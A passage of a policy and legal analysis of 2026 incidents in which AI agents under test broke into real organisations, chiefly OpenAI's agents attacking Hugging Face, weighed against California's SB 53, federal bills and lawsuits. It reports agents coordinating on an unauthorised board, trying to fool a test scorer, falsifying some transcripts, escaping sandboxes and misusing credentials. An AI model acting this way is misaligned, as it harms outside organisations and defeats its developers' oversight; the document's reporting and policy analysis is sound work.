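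The fullest account of the agents' behaviour comes from outsiders. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that roughly 1,200 agents used an unauthorised message board and sent more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of the agents joined the attack. Wijk and Cotra work for METR and Greenblatt for Redwood Research, both AI safety organisations.

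Hugging Face's own numbers are smaller because they cover only its side of the incident. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) counts more than 17,000 recorded events and reports unauthorised access to a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials. The company found no sign that anyone had tampered with the public models it hosts. It told law enforcement about the break-in before publishing the disclosure.

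Much of the trouble started with tasks that no agent could complete. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the test (22%), and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board during the incident. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it, whereas OpenAI had first described the attack as an attempt to steal the answers. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not include the check that the agents were trying to get past.

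### Nobody was hurt

California has four categories of critical safety incident. The first three, which concern model weights, catastrophic risk and loss of control, require actual harm, according to the text on Counsel Stack. The Hugging Face break-in did not kill or injure anyone, and it caused far less than $1 billion in damage.

Loss of control is the most frustrating of the three, because under the statute a developer must report it only if it hurts someone. An ordinary reader would probably say that a company whose 700 agents are attacking a stranger's servers has lost control of them, and OpenAI itself treats the episode as evidence that such incidents are now possible.

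That leaves the fourth category, deception of the developer. Arnold and Llerena divide it into three elements. They think the incident may have met one or more of them, but find it far less clear that it met all three. They wrote in July, before the detailed reports came out, and those reports change part of the answer.

**Did the models deceive OpenAI to subvert its controls or monitoring?** In July the evidence was mixed. The agents had bypassed restrictions and tried to pass a test with stolen information, but they might only have been using every means available to solve the task. Nobody outside OpenAI knew whether they had tried to hide their actions.

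The August investigation found that agents had researched ways to alter the records of their own actions, and that about 7% of the transcripts the investigators evaluated contained some falsified entries, all on a small scale. A lawyer for OpenAI could still argue that the agents were trying to fool a test scorer, and that a scorer isn't part of the company's "controls or monitoring". The attempt was also pointless, given how the scorer worked. But the clause covers deceptive techniques used "to subvert" controls, which seems to refer to the deception's purpose, whether or not it succeeds. Given these findings, this element looks more likely than not to be satisfied.

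California's AI law excludes deceptive behaviour only when it occurs in a test designed to elicit it, and the break-in probably happened outside such a test. ExploitGym was designed to measure hacking ability within a controlled environment, and OpenAI had no plan to find out whether its agents would falsify records or attack a real company. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* therefore reads the exclusion too broadly when it describes the law as expressly excluding the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running.

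An earlier episode in the same article fits the purpose of the exclusion better. A researcher challenged an early version of Anthropic's Mythos to escape from an isolated system and send a message back, and it did. If the model had deceived its developer to get out, that would have been close to what the researcher asked for. But Mythos then found a way to the wider internet, which the researcher hadn't asked for, so even this case isn't entirely clear.

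The hardest element to satisfy is that the incident demonstrated materially increased catastrophic risk. Arnold and Llerena point out that it caused limited financial harm and no injuries, far short of the mass casualties or billion-dollar damage in the statute. The possible consequences of a failure generally grow as models become more capable, so it is hard to say which incident "demonstrates" an increase.

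Still, an event can reveal a danger without causing much damage. One of the outside investigators calls the incident "a major warning shot" in Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, and OpenAI uses the same phrase. If the same agents had been looking for something in a hospital's network, the result could have been far worse.

The law doesn't specify how large a "material" increase is or what to compare it with, so two honest developers could reach opposite conclusions from the same estimate. Suppose an expert put the chance of a catastrophe at 1 in 10,000 per year before the incident and 1 in 2,000 afterwards. The risk is five times higher, which sounds material, but it has risen by only 0.04 percentage points, which may not.

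Requiring all three elements at once makes the category narrower still. If a lawyer thought there was a 70% chance of satisfying the first, 80% for the second and 30% for the third, and treated them as independent, the chance of satisfying all three would be

0.7 × 0.8 × 0.3 ≈ 0.17

or about 17%. These figures are only illustrative, but they show how a company could conclude in good faith that it had nothing to report, even after an incident this serious.

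### The state's view

Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at California's Office of Emergency Services, told legislators on 10 August that the OpenAI incident "did not meet the threshold" for SB 53 (transcript in CalMatters, *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection*, 2026). Snow also acknowledged that the state knew about the recent break-ins from voluntary public disclosures rather than mandatory reports.

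The exchange on this point covered the developer's size and the casualty and damage figures, but not the deception category. Snow spoke 16 days before the public learned that agents had falsified records. The office's conclusion is clearly right for the three categories that require harm, but less certain for the fourth, deception. OpenAI's witness at the hearing declined to classify the incident definitively under the law while the company was still investigating.

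Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, thought the law had "gaping holes". She asked whether the state's reporting portal had received any reports. Snow replied that the office was working with OpenAI and Anthropic on the incidents, but gave no number. The office had briefed frontier developers on their duties and was still evaluating whether the thresholds should change.

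A spokesperson for the office later told Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, that SB 53 isn't meant to make AI companies report every cybersecurity incident. That is sensible, because a state office has little use for a report each time an employee loses a laptop or clicks on a bad link. But the Hugging Face break-in was different because the AI models carried out the attack. A rule could exclude routine breaches by covering only incidents in which a model itself gained access to a system without permission.

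### What voluntary disclosure supplied

OpenAI disclosed the incident publicly on 21 July, soon after it understood what had happened. If the incident had been reportable and California's 15-day period had started on 20 July, the company would have had until 4 August to report it to the state. It would have filed that report through the confidential portal described in Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*, and would not have had to include much beyond a short description. Bauer-Kahan thought OpenAI's promised report would probably help the state more than anything it would receive under SB 53.

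OpenAI released its account of the break-in in stages that it controlled. On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) named the test and one of the models and described the attack in general terms, but didn't mention the message board or the earlier trouble in May. A week later, the company added that its agents had used exposed credentials to enter four accounts on other services. Fortune (2026) reports that security researchers and executives pressed OpenAI hard for a fuller explanation, which it began to give at the Black Hat security conference in early August.

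The most useful material came on 26 August, when OpenAI published a 37-page technical report and the outside investigators published 91 pages, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). Platformer notes that no one had required OpenAI to disclose this much detail.

In July, Arnold and Llerena listed what policymakers would need to know about such an incident. By the end of August, the public had answers to several of their questions. OpenAI had seen similar behaviour before. Its security team noticed something was wrong eight days after the break-in began. The models had been running without safeguards that OpenAI uses in its products, and a later test by the company showed that restoring the ChatGPT set-up could reduce the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure more than a hundredfold.

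Other questions remained open, mainly those about OpenAI's own decisions. The investigators had agreed to its terms before they started:

- OpenAI set the dates at 26 June to 13 July, which left out both the discovery in late May and the company's response from 19 July.
- The earlier training incidents, the later break-in to OpenAI's own infrastructure, its internal investigation and its planned repairs were all out of scope.
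- OpenAI could remove non-public information, though the investigators could describe the terms and state whether it had removed anything important to their conclusions.

The scope did not include whether staff should have stopped the evaluation, although the 27 June alert fell within the dates. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode AI, told Mission Local that the researchers had done a good job but had barely discussed "OpenAI's organizational failures".

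The investigators acted with some independence from OpenAI. When they pointed out gaps in the data, the company invited them back twice and gave them more. They stated that OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions, apart from exceptions noted in the text. They also admitted knowing that a harsh report could discourage other developers from inviting outsiders in, and that this affected some of their judgements about drafting and redaction, though they stood by their findings.

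### OpenAI's pauses

OpenAI also chose to stop some of its work. After the incident it locked away the model mainly responsible and delayed some training. In August it announced a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release. Reinforcement learning is a stage of training that rewards a model for good results. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* notes that other research and customer products continued. The company's largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold in late August.

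In a further pause, from 20 September to 1 October, OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models, according to the company's *Managing frontier AI risk*. The pause followed the incident in which an agent in training got online and staff took about two and a half hours to stop it. The changes made after the Hugging Face break-in hadn't prevented another loss of containment, although this one appears to have been much less serious.

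These pauses delayed OpenAI while its competitors carried on, which is decent evidence that the company took the problem seriously. But OpenAI decided when each pause began, what it covered and how much improvement was enough to end it. A Google DeepMind employee, quoted by The Next Web, doubted that voluntary pauses would work for the whole industry: "Do you think xAI would ever slow down voluntarily?"

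### How the other developers compare

After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic reviewed about 141,000 logs of its own tests and found its first three cases of Claude entering the systems of real organisations. Anthropic's witness, Kyla Guru, told the California hearing that the company had halted its testing, notified the organisations and its partners, and asked an outside group to review the findings. Anthropic made its first disclosure on 30 July, nine days after OpenAI's.

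In these three cases, Claude reached the internet without breaking out of the test environment, which an outside evaluator had left connected by mistake. Claude's instructions said it had no connection. The organisations it entered had names very similar to those of the invented targets in the test.

Three cases in 141,000 logs is about one in 47,000. At that rate, a developer that ran a million such tests would expect around 21 break-ins, and it might not know about any of them unless it searched. The rate at other companies could be quite different, but a developer that has disclosed nothing may not have searched for break-ins.

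By 9 September Anthropic had disclosed four incidents. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, which it published that month, judged the models' behaviour misaligned because they discounted evidence that their surroundings were real. In one case, Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic found no attempt at concealment in any of the four, and it is hard to subvert a control that was left off by mistake, so the incidents fit California's deception category even less well than the OpenAI incident does.

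Meta and Google have since confirmed break-ins too. CNN covered Meta's case in August in *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing*, and Snow had listed Meta among the affected developers on 10 August. Google's case followed in September, and the Indian Express described it in *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI*. It is less clear who first noticed these incidents or how soon the affected companies learned of them.

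| Developer | How the incidents came to light | When the public learned |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Hugging Face detected the intrusion; OpenAI later traced it to its own agents | 16 July, with OpenAI's role disclosed on 21 July |
| Anthropic | A search of old test logs found the first three | From 30 July; four cases by 9 September |
| Meta | The company confirmed a break-in | By 10 August |
| Google | The company confirmed break-ins at three companies | September |

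OpenAI's disclosures weren't complete either. According to Mission Local, Reuters linked OpenAI's agents to the May hijacking of a German website, which the company hadn't disclosed. The public can't tell from voluntary reports how many similar cases remain undisclosed.

### Would SB 1047 have helped?

In 2024 California came close to enacting a stronger law, Senate Bill 1047, also by Scott Wiener. The state Senate passed it by 32 votes to 1, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* (2024). The bill would have required frontier developers to assess whether their products could cause mass deaths or cripple infrastructure, to undergo annual outside audits and to be able to shut their models down. Governor Newsom vetoed it that September, after eight members of Congress from California wrote to him calling the concerns behind it "hypothetical".

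Wiener now says the Hugging Face incident would have been covered, because the bill could be triggered in several ways. Calvin thinks mandatory audits and other duties could have helped prevent such incidents. A former OpenAI employee told Mission Local that the bill would have brought California's AI policy forward by roughly two years.

Newsom's office replied that he had signed SB 53, another bill by Wiener, which the state can update as threats change. In his veto message, Newsom had argued that focusing on the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security. Zoe Lofgren and Ro Khanna, two of the members of Congress who signed the letter, said they didn't regret it. Khanna prefers federal regulation.

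The evidence partly supports both sides. OpenAI's main model was comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, so a law aimed at the biggest models would probably have covered it. But Guru told the hearing that one of Anthropic's incidents involved a model that wasn't at the frontier, which supports Newsom's objection. That objection is awkward for Newsom, though, because SB 53 also uses a computing-power threshold.

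SB 1047's shutdown requirement might have made little difference in July, because OpenAI began stopping the tests on the day it understood the problem. Until then, nobody there had put the warnings together and decided to act. An outside auditor might have noticed that nobody was watching these evaluations closely, but an annual audit could also have finished in April, just before the trouble began. The bill would probably have given the state more information, which is a good argument for it, but there is much less reason to think it would have stopped the attack.

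### Reporting near misses

The most obvious fix is to remove the requirement that someone be injured. *The FRONTIER Act*, a federal bill whose July text comes from Rep. Trahan's office, uses almost the same four categories as California but counts any loss of control of a frontier model, and any unauthorised access to model weights, whether or not anyone is injured. Arnold and Llerena would go further and require reports of events that are unexpected, indicate advanced abilities in areas such as cyber or biology, or reveal a failure of safety or security.

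The AI Kill Switch Act, another federal bill, was introduced on 23 July and names the Hugging Face incident as evidence that models can evade human control. But according to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, it requires reports only of events "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". The attack happened during a structured test, so the requirement would not cover it. The bill's draft was dated 13 July, before anyone had disclosed the intrusion, which probably explains the mismatch.

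The table applies four possible triggers to three events. The last is a simple hypothetical rule that an inspector could check against a log.

| Trigger for a report | OpenAI agents reach the internet, late May | Hugging Face break-in, July | Anthropic's first three cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 as it stands | No | Arguable | No |
| FRONTIER Act, July text: loss of control | Arguable | Probably | Arguable |
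| AI Kill Switch Act | Arguable, because it happened in training | Probably not | Probably not |
| A model in training or testing reaches any outside system that its developer hasn't approved | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Besides its breadth, the hypothetical rule has the advantage that two people with the same network records should agree on whether it applies. They would not have to decide what a model intended or how likely a catastrophe had become, so a developer could report before it finished investigating.

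If OpenAI had needed to report within 15 days of noticing unauthorised internet access in late May, its report would have been due around mid-June, about a month before the attack. A short notice to a state office probably wouldn't have stopped the attack by itself. But someone at OpenAI would have had to write it, and a senior person would probably have had to approve it, so the leaders dealing with the July outage would have been more likely to know about the earlier incident.

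A broad rule could produce many reports. METR documented dozens of incidents of agents misbehaving across the major AI companies, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. METR proposes that companies log all such incidents systematically and send only the most serious for deeper, independent investigation. Arnold and Llerena similarly suggest light requirements for a wide range of events and heavier ones for a narrow range. A company could send a simple notice while containing the problem and explain the details later. Even a small office should be able to handle dozens of short notices a year.

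### Unreleased models and the power to ask questions

SB 53 already covers some unreleased models, because it defines frontier models by their training rather than their release. But the confidential summaries that large developers send the state about internal use don't have to cover every failed test. Arnold and Llerena argue that the law should focus more on models inside companies, which are often more capable than public ones and may have fewer safeguards.

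To extend the law to testing, lawmakers would also have to choose carefully which models it covers. A rule that applied only above 10²⁶ computing operations could miss the less advanced model in Anthropic's incidents. Guru raised the possibility of lowering the threshold. The law could instead cover every model that a large developer tests for hacking, whatever its size, because the danger to an outside company comes from what the model does.

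A developer can't report an incident it hasn't noticed. OpenAI had monitors that read its models' written reasoning for signs of trouble, but it wasn't running them on these evaluations. It estimates that its current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before agents broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI may be slightly overestimating, because it improved its monitors after studying the incident. Still, a requirement to monitor dangerous tests might have prevented the attack, which no requirement to report it afterwards could have done.

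Arnold and Llerena also want agencies to have rulemaking power, which would let an agency adjust the list of reportable events as it learns which ones are informative, without waiting for the legislature. The FRONTIER Act would give narrow rulemaking authority to a new Commerce Department official, who would also receive incident reports, according to the *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office. An agency could keep expanding the list, so the authority would need limits.

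Investigative powers matter more for an incident like this one. An official who could demand records and interview staff could have asked why the evaluation continued after 27 June, a question the outside investigators couldn't examine. Members of Congress demanded key records from OpenAI, but with little success, according to Mission Local. California's attorney general sued the company in November (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*), but a lawsuit is a slow way to find out what happened.

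An agency would need money and expertise to use such powers well. The outside investigators used roughly $400,000 worth of free access to AI models, mostly because there were more than a thousand extremely long transcripts, too much for any human to read. They had to hand much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable. A state disaster office without comparable resources could obtain every record and still fail to understand the incident. It could hire outside experts, as long as the agency, not the developer, chose the questions.

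### OpenAI asks for a stronger law

On 3 August Hugging Face's chief executive called for compulsory disclosure of such attacks. On 21 August OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53 by requiring developers to monitor frontier models for potentially serious incidents during training and evaluation, and to have stronger cybersecurity throughout development. This was a notable change for OpenAI, which had strongly opposed SB 1047 and hadn't supported SB 53 until Newsom signed it.

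The request was fairly narrow, because OpenAI defined a serious incident as conduct that could get past another organisation's security controls and compromise its confidential information. That definition would cover the Hugging Face attack. It might not cover uploading a malicious package to a public repository or taking over a website, since neither necessarily exposes anything confidential. It probably wouldn't have covered the first unauthorised internet access in May either.

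Some people suspected that OpenAI had commercial reasons for asking California for more regulation. Darren Kimura, who runs a company that sells AI control systems, said in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) that the extra cost of staff and monitoring could create a "moat" around established developers. He also accepted that the new protections might be necessary. OpenAI had made much the same argument about costs a year before, when it opposed state rules, writing that large firms could absorb compliance costs but "early-stage teams often cannot".

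The suspicion is more convincing for monitoring than for reporting. OpenAI acknowledges that its new monitoring needs a lot of computing power, which a smaller competitor may struggle to afford, while a short incident report costs very little to write. Most of SB 53's duties apply only to large developers, so a start-up would face the expensive requirements only if California extended them to smaller companies. A rule that helps OpenAI commercially can still be good, but the company's possible commercial interest is a reason for legislators to write the definition themselves instead of copying OpenAI's.

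Calvin welcomed OpenAI's specific request because many policymakers are still surprised that a model can be dangerous before its release. But OpenAI made the request in the last days of the legislature's session, and California doesn't appear to have changed SB 53's reporting duty since. New York and Illinois will start to enforce the same four categories on 1 January 2027. If another developer's agents break into a company next year without hurting anyone, the developer's lawyers will have to work through the same three elements for all three states.

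## How is the law enforced without a technical standard?

The Midas Project, an AI watchdog, accused OpenAI of breaking California's SB 53 less than six weeks after the law took effect (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*). The complaint concerned GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that OpenAI released in early February 2026. SB 53 sets no level of security, so the dispute was over a few words in OpenAI's own safety framework.

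### When a company's framework becomes the rule

The Midas Project's argument has four steps:

1. SB 53 requires a large developer to comply with the framework it publishes.
2. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires special safeguards for models with high cybersecurity risk, to stop them from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding what they can do.
3. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model to reach the High level for cybersecurity.
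4. OpenAI didn't appear to have put those safeguards in place before the release.

OpenAI rejects the second step. It reads the framework as requiring the safeguards only when high cyber risk occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. It was confident it had complied with SB 53.

On the Midas Project's reading, an investigator needs to know only how OpenAI classified the model, which Altman had already announced. On OpenAI's reading, the investigator also needs to know how autonomous the model is. OpenAI relied on substitute tests and the judgement of internal experts to conclude that the model lacked long-range autonomy, but acknowledged that it has no definitive way to measure this. The Midas Project replied that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model already topped global benchmarks for autonomous work. That result is relevant,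 but it shows only that the model beat its competitors, because nobody had set a score at which long-range autonomy begins.

OpenAI conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had tried to clarify it in the safety report published with the model. Nathan Calvin of Encode didn't find the original wording ambiguous. The timing is awkward for OpenAI either way, because it explained the rule in the same report as its test results, after it had seen them. SB 53 requires a developer to publish and justify any material change to its framework, but OpenAI presented this as an explanation, not a change.

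A court could plausibly side with either of them. Judges often interpret an unclear contract against the party that wrote it, which would hurt OpenAI, but they are also reluctant to penalise someone for breaking an unclear rule. No court appears to have decided which approach applies to a document that a statute requires a company to write.

In February, the California Attorney General's office would neither confirm nor deny that it was investigating the complaint, and it doesn't seem to have announced a finding or a fine since. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, called the alleged violation "especially embarrassing given how low the floor SB 53 sets is". But a low requirement can still be hard to enforce if its meaning depends on an ability that nobody can measure.

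### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

The state's main case uses much older law. Attorney General Rob Bonta began investigating OpenAI in September 2026, after the Hugging Face break-in, and subpoenaed the company at the start of October, according to Duball's *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*. Bonta argued then that developers have "a moral and legal responsibility" to make sure their models don't carry out cyberattacks, even during testing.

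On 16 November Bonta sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC, the company it oversees, in San Francisco Superior Court. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* makes these main allegations, none of which a court has yet tested:

- OpenAI tested models that it knew to be dangerous in a "flawed and exploitable testing environment", after removing the safeguards it uses in its products.
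- In the weeks before the attack, it ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped and were misusing other people's resources.
- It assured the public that it ran such tests under strict control and constant oversight, while failing to comply with its own internal policies.
- Its agents carried out similar attacks elsewhere, including on foreign government databases with sensitive health information, and gained administrator access to critical OpenAI systems.
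- It obstructed the investigation by answering subpoenas with blog posts, other public information and redacted copies of a few dozen messages.

In its complaint, the state also alleges that OpenAI admitted to Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. At a press conference, Bonta called the Hugging Face attack "only one of 80 known incidents" (Barmann, 2026, *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*).

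An admission by the defendant is stronger evidence than most allegations, but the number is hard to interpret without a definition of losing control. An agent that reads one forbidden web page and a group of agents that takes over a server could each count as one loss. OpenAI gave a different figure on 30 September, saying it had sent notices to 100 outside organisations. Duball reports that the notices covered cases in which a model bypassed someone's security controls, may have disrupted an online service, or otherwise harmed an outside website. One loss of control could lead to several notices or to none, so neither figure can be used to check the other. SB 53's category for loss of control requires death or injury, so the count under that law might well be zero.

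### The two claims and what they could cost

Bonta's first claim is under California's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. His second is that OpenAI is a public nuisance, roughly meaning that it unreasonably interferes with rights or safety that the public shares. Nuisance law traditionally deals with things like polluted rivers and blocked roads. Here the alleged nuisance is the danger to anyone with a computer on the internet. *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), the California Attorney General's press release about the suit, argues that the public shouldn't have to pay to protect itself from OpenAI's "unsafe experiments".

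The complaint's first page doesn't list SB 53 among the laws on which the suit is based, and the main press accounts don't mention a claim under it. The state could still try to use SB 53 indirectly, because the Unfair Competition Law's ban on "unlawful" practices lets a plaintiff rely on breaches of other statutes. The allegation that OpenAI broke its internal policies resembles an SB 53 claim, but only policies in the published framework would count under that law. The Office of Emergency Services' view that the incident fell below SB 53's threshold didn't bind Bonta.

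The civil penalty is $2,500 per violation against each defendant, according to Smalley (2026), in *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*. If a judge treated each of 80 losses of control as one violation by each of the two named defendants, the total would be

80 × 2 × $2,500 = $400,000

which is less than half the maximum for a single violation of SB 53. But if the judge counted each customer who saw a misleading statement, a million customers would make the total $5 billion. The method of counting therefore matters far more than the $2,500.

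Bonta also wants OpenAI to repay money that people lost and, as Boone reports, to give up any profits from the practices Bonta calls risky. The court-ordered changes could matter more than any of these payments. An injunction might, for example, require OpenAI to disconnect its test networks from the internet or to stop a suspicious run within a fixed time. Such an order could hold OpenAI to a quantified criterion backed by penalties, but it wouldn't bind other companies.

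OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major laboratory has identified. Smalley reports that the company says it has, since July, published a technical report and a separate independent one, notified affected organisations, strengthened safeguards, and created a framework for finding and disclosing further cases. OpenAI also said it would keep working with Bonta's office on safety standards for the whole industry.

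The complaint that OpenAI was singled out has some merit, because Anthropic, Meta and Google have also confirmed break-ins. But OpenAI's incident was the largest, and prosecutors don't have to sue every company at once.

### What the state has to prove

If the law set a limit for containment, as it does for head injuries in a car crash, a prosecutor could show that OpenAI had exceeded it. Without such a limit, the case is likely to depend on whether OpenAI should have foreseen the attack, whether it took reasonable care, and whether its public statements were misleading. The legal tests differ between the two claims, and the state may not need to prove all three points for each.

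Bonta calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". The warnings in May and June support this, as do statements OpenAI has made over nearly a decade about AI-powered cyberattacks. OpenAI can answer that the attack was unprecedented and that warnings always look clearer afterwards. It can also point out that the leaders who let the tests resume in July didn't know about the earlier messages between agents. This last defence is weak, because courts generally treat what employees learn in their jobs as known to the company, and failing to pass warnings up to leaders may itself be careless.

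The two sides seem to disagree about how OpenAI found out that it had lost control. According to the complaint, OpenAI claims it learned this only after Hugging Face informed it. In its published account, OpenAI credits an internal alert on 19 July. The difference affects how well OpenAI's monitoring appears to have worked.

Reasonable care is harder to pin down. The judge Learned Hand gave a well-known test for negligence in 1947, under which a company is careless if it skips a precaution when

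B < P × L

where B is the cost of the precaution, P the probability of harm without it, and L the size of the loss. Neither of Bonta's claims is an ordinary negligence claim, but a court that has to decide whether a risk was unreasonable will probably weigh similar things.

Say that pausing a set of tests would cost $5 million and a break-in would do $100 million of damage. The pause is worth its cost if the chance of a break-in is above 5%. Staff who honestly put the chance at 1% could carry on. Now an alert goes off, of a kind that appears before 90% of break-ins but also in 10% of harmless runs. The new probability is

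(0.01 × 0.9) / (0.01 × 0.9 + 0.99 × 0.1) ≈ 0.08

or 8%, which is enough to justify stopping. A second, independent alert of the same kind would raise it to about 45%. So a company could be careful in May and careless in July while doing exactly the same thing, provided that somebody there knew about both alerts.

All the inputs in this example are invented, and the lack of real figures would be a problem in court too. The state's experts would assume a large loss and a reliable alert, while OpenAI's would assume a small loss and frequent false alarms. No public data could prove either side wrong, because developers publish almost nothing about how often their alerts are false.

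OpenAI can also point to what other developers do. Common practice is useful but not conclusive evidence of what is reasonable. In a 1932 case about tugboats without working radios, Judge Hand held that a whole industry can be too slow to adopt an available precaution. If every large developer ran dangerous tests without enough monitoring, they may all have been careless.

The claim about misleading statements could be the easiest to prove, because a court can compare OpenAI's words with its conduct without deciding how safe a laboratory should be. The claim still depends heavily on the wording, since "appropriate safeguards" could describe almost anything. A promise of constant oversight is much more specific, and OpenAI has acknowledged that it wasn't running its reasoning monitors on the tests that led to the break-in. A court would need to see the original statements, their dates and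 what else OpenAI disclosed at the time, because the state's paraphrase may be stronger than what the company promised.

A numerical standard wouldn't end such disputes. Federal law, for example, expressly allows people to sue a carmaker even if the car met every safety standard. But a standard gives both sides a common starting point, and a company that has clearly failed it has much less to argue about.

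### Other states, private groups and the FTC

Before Bonta acted, fifteen other attorneys general, all Republicans, wrote to Altman on 3 August in a letter published by the Iowa Attorney General (2026). They told OpenAI to preserve its records, warned it not to retaliate against whistleblowers, and suggested that it might have broken consumer-protection and data-privacy laws.

The states also asked OpenAI to stop all internal tests that prompt its models to attempt advanced attacks, until it could show that it would run them "in a controlled and responsible way". The request is understandable after July, but OpenAI also uses those tests to find out whether a model has reached the company's High or Critical level. The states didn't specify in the letter what OpenAI would have to show before resuming the tests, so the company could have stopped for months without knowing how to satisfy them.

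The Alabama Attorney General (2026) followed with a subpoena under section 8-19-9 of the state's code, part of its deceptive trade practices law. Announcing the subpoena on 24 August, the attorney general accused OpenAI of a "complete lack of oversight". At the federal level, Duball mentions reports at the end of September that the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces national consumer-protection law, was likely to escalate a probe of OpenAI and other developers. The commission doesn't appear to have announced a case since.

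Many of the other state actions against OpenAI concern what ChatGPT tells its users. In June, Florida sued the company, accusing it of concealing serious risks to the public, including children, in what the state's Attorney General calls the first such suit by a state (*Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*). Several states subpoenaed OpenAI that month over possible harm to users (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI hit with multistate probe into possible user harm*). By mid-November, at least eight states were suing over its chatbot, according to Boone. These cases don't test containment or the protection of model weights, but they rely on similar arguments about deception.

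On 12 November, four private groups sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX, also under the Unfair Competition Law. They want to halt further development, according to LAist's *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026). Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) alleges that the companies have no reliable way to control their models. It lists incidents including a false report to the Philadelphia police and unauthorised access to an Australian government healthcare database.

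This suit is harder to win than California's. Private plaintiffs under the law generally have to show that they lost money or property because of the practice, while the Attorney General doesn't. A judge may also hesitate to stop an entire industry without a statute that specifies when work could resume.

California has another source of leverage over OpenAI. When the company restructured in October 2025, Bonta agreed not to oppose the change in return for commitments set out in a memorandum. On safety and security, the new for-profit company's directors must consider only OpenAI's mission and not shareholders' financial interests. The safety committee of the non-profit that oversees the company can require extra precautions and halt a model's release. These powers are stronger than those of most board committees, but the memorandum doesn't specify a result that would oblige the committee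 to use them. The complaint's first page doesn't cite the agreement.

### The order that took Anthropic's models offline

The most forceful federal action of 2026 lasted less than three weeks. On 12 June, ten days after Trump signed the order creating a voluntary testing process, the Commerce Department wrote to Anthropic that it would need a licence before giving any foreign national access to its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The requirement covered Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic couldn't reliably sort its users by nationality, so within hours it disabled both models for everyone.

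The department used an "is informed" letter, which imposes a licence requirement on a named company immediately, without the usual public consultation on a new rule. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds:

- Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security.
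- Section 744.22(b) of the Export Administration Regulations, which covers goods and technology that might reach the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia.

Both grounds are real, but this was a new use of them. When customers use Fable 5 over the internet, the model weights stay with Anthropic and the customers receive only answers. The department's published opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 indicate that remote access to software isn't an export if no technology or source code is transferred. A pending bill, the Remote Access Security Act, would give the department power over remote access, which suggests that some members of Congress think it lacks that power now. But the regulations define technology broadly enough that a model's detailed instructions for an attack might qualify.

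*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) considered the authority plausible but the facts unclear. David Sacks, giving the government's account, said a trusted partner had broken through Fable's safeguards and could get it to produce a working cyber weapon, and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic said the tester had found a narrow jailbreak that revealed a few minor flaws, which other public models could also find.

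Both descriptions could fit the same test. With no agreed measure of how serious a jailbreak is, neither side could show that the other was wrong. According to The Express Tribune's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US order limiting foreign access*, the company warned that applying the same standard to everyone would "essentially halt all new model deployments". This is a self-interested prediction, but determined testers find jailbreaks in most models, so a rule that allowed none would probably have that effect.

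On 26 June the department let selected American organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, after Anthropic agreed to security commitments, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*. Anthropic restored global access to Fable the next day. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) describes the result as a fragile truce. A customer with employees in Canada had meanwhile sued to cancel the directive, arguing that it exceeded the government's legal powers.

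The episode shows that the federal government can remove a model from the market very quickly, which could be valuable in a real emergency. But no public document specified in advance how well Fable had to resist a jailbreak. Rozenshtein calls the order a "standardless export letter" and notes that Anthropic was already fighting the Pentagon in court over a separate blacklisting. When officials can act without a stated criterion, it is very hard to tell whether they made a justified safety decision or acted on a grudge.

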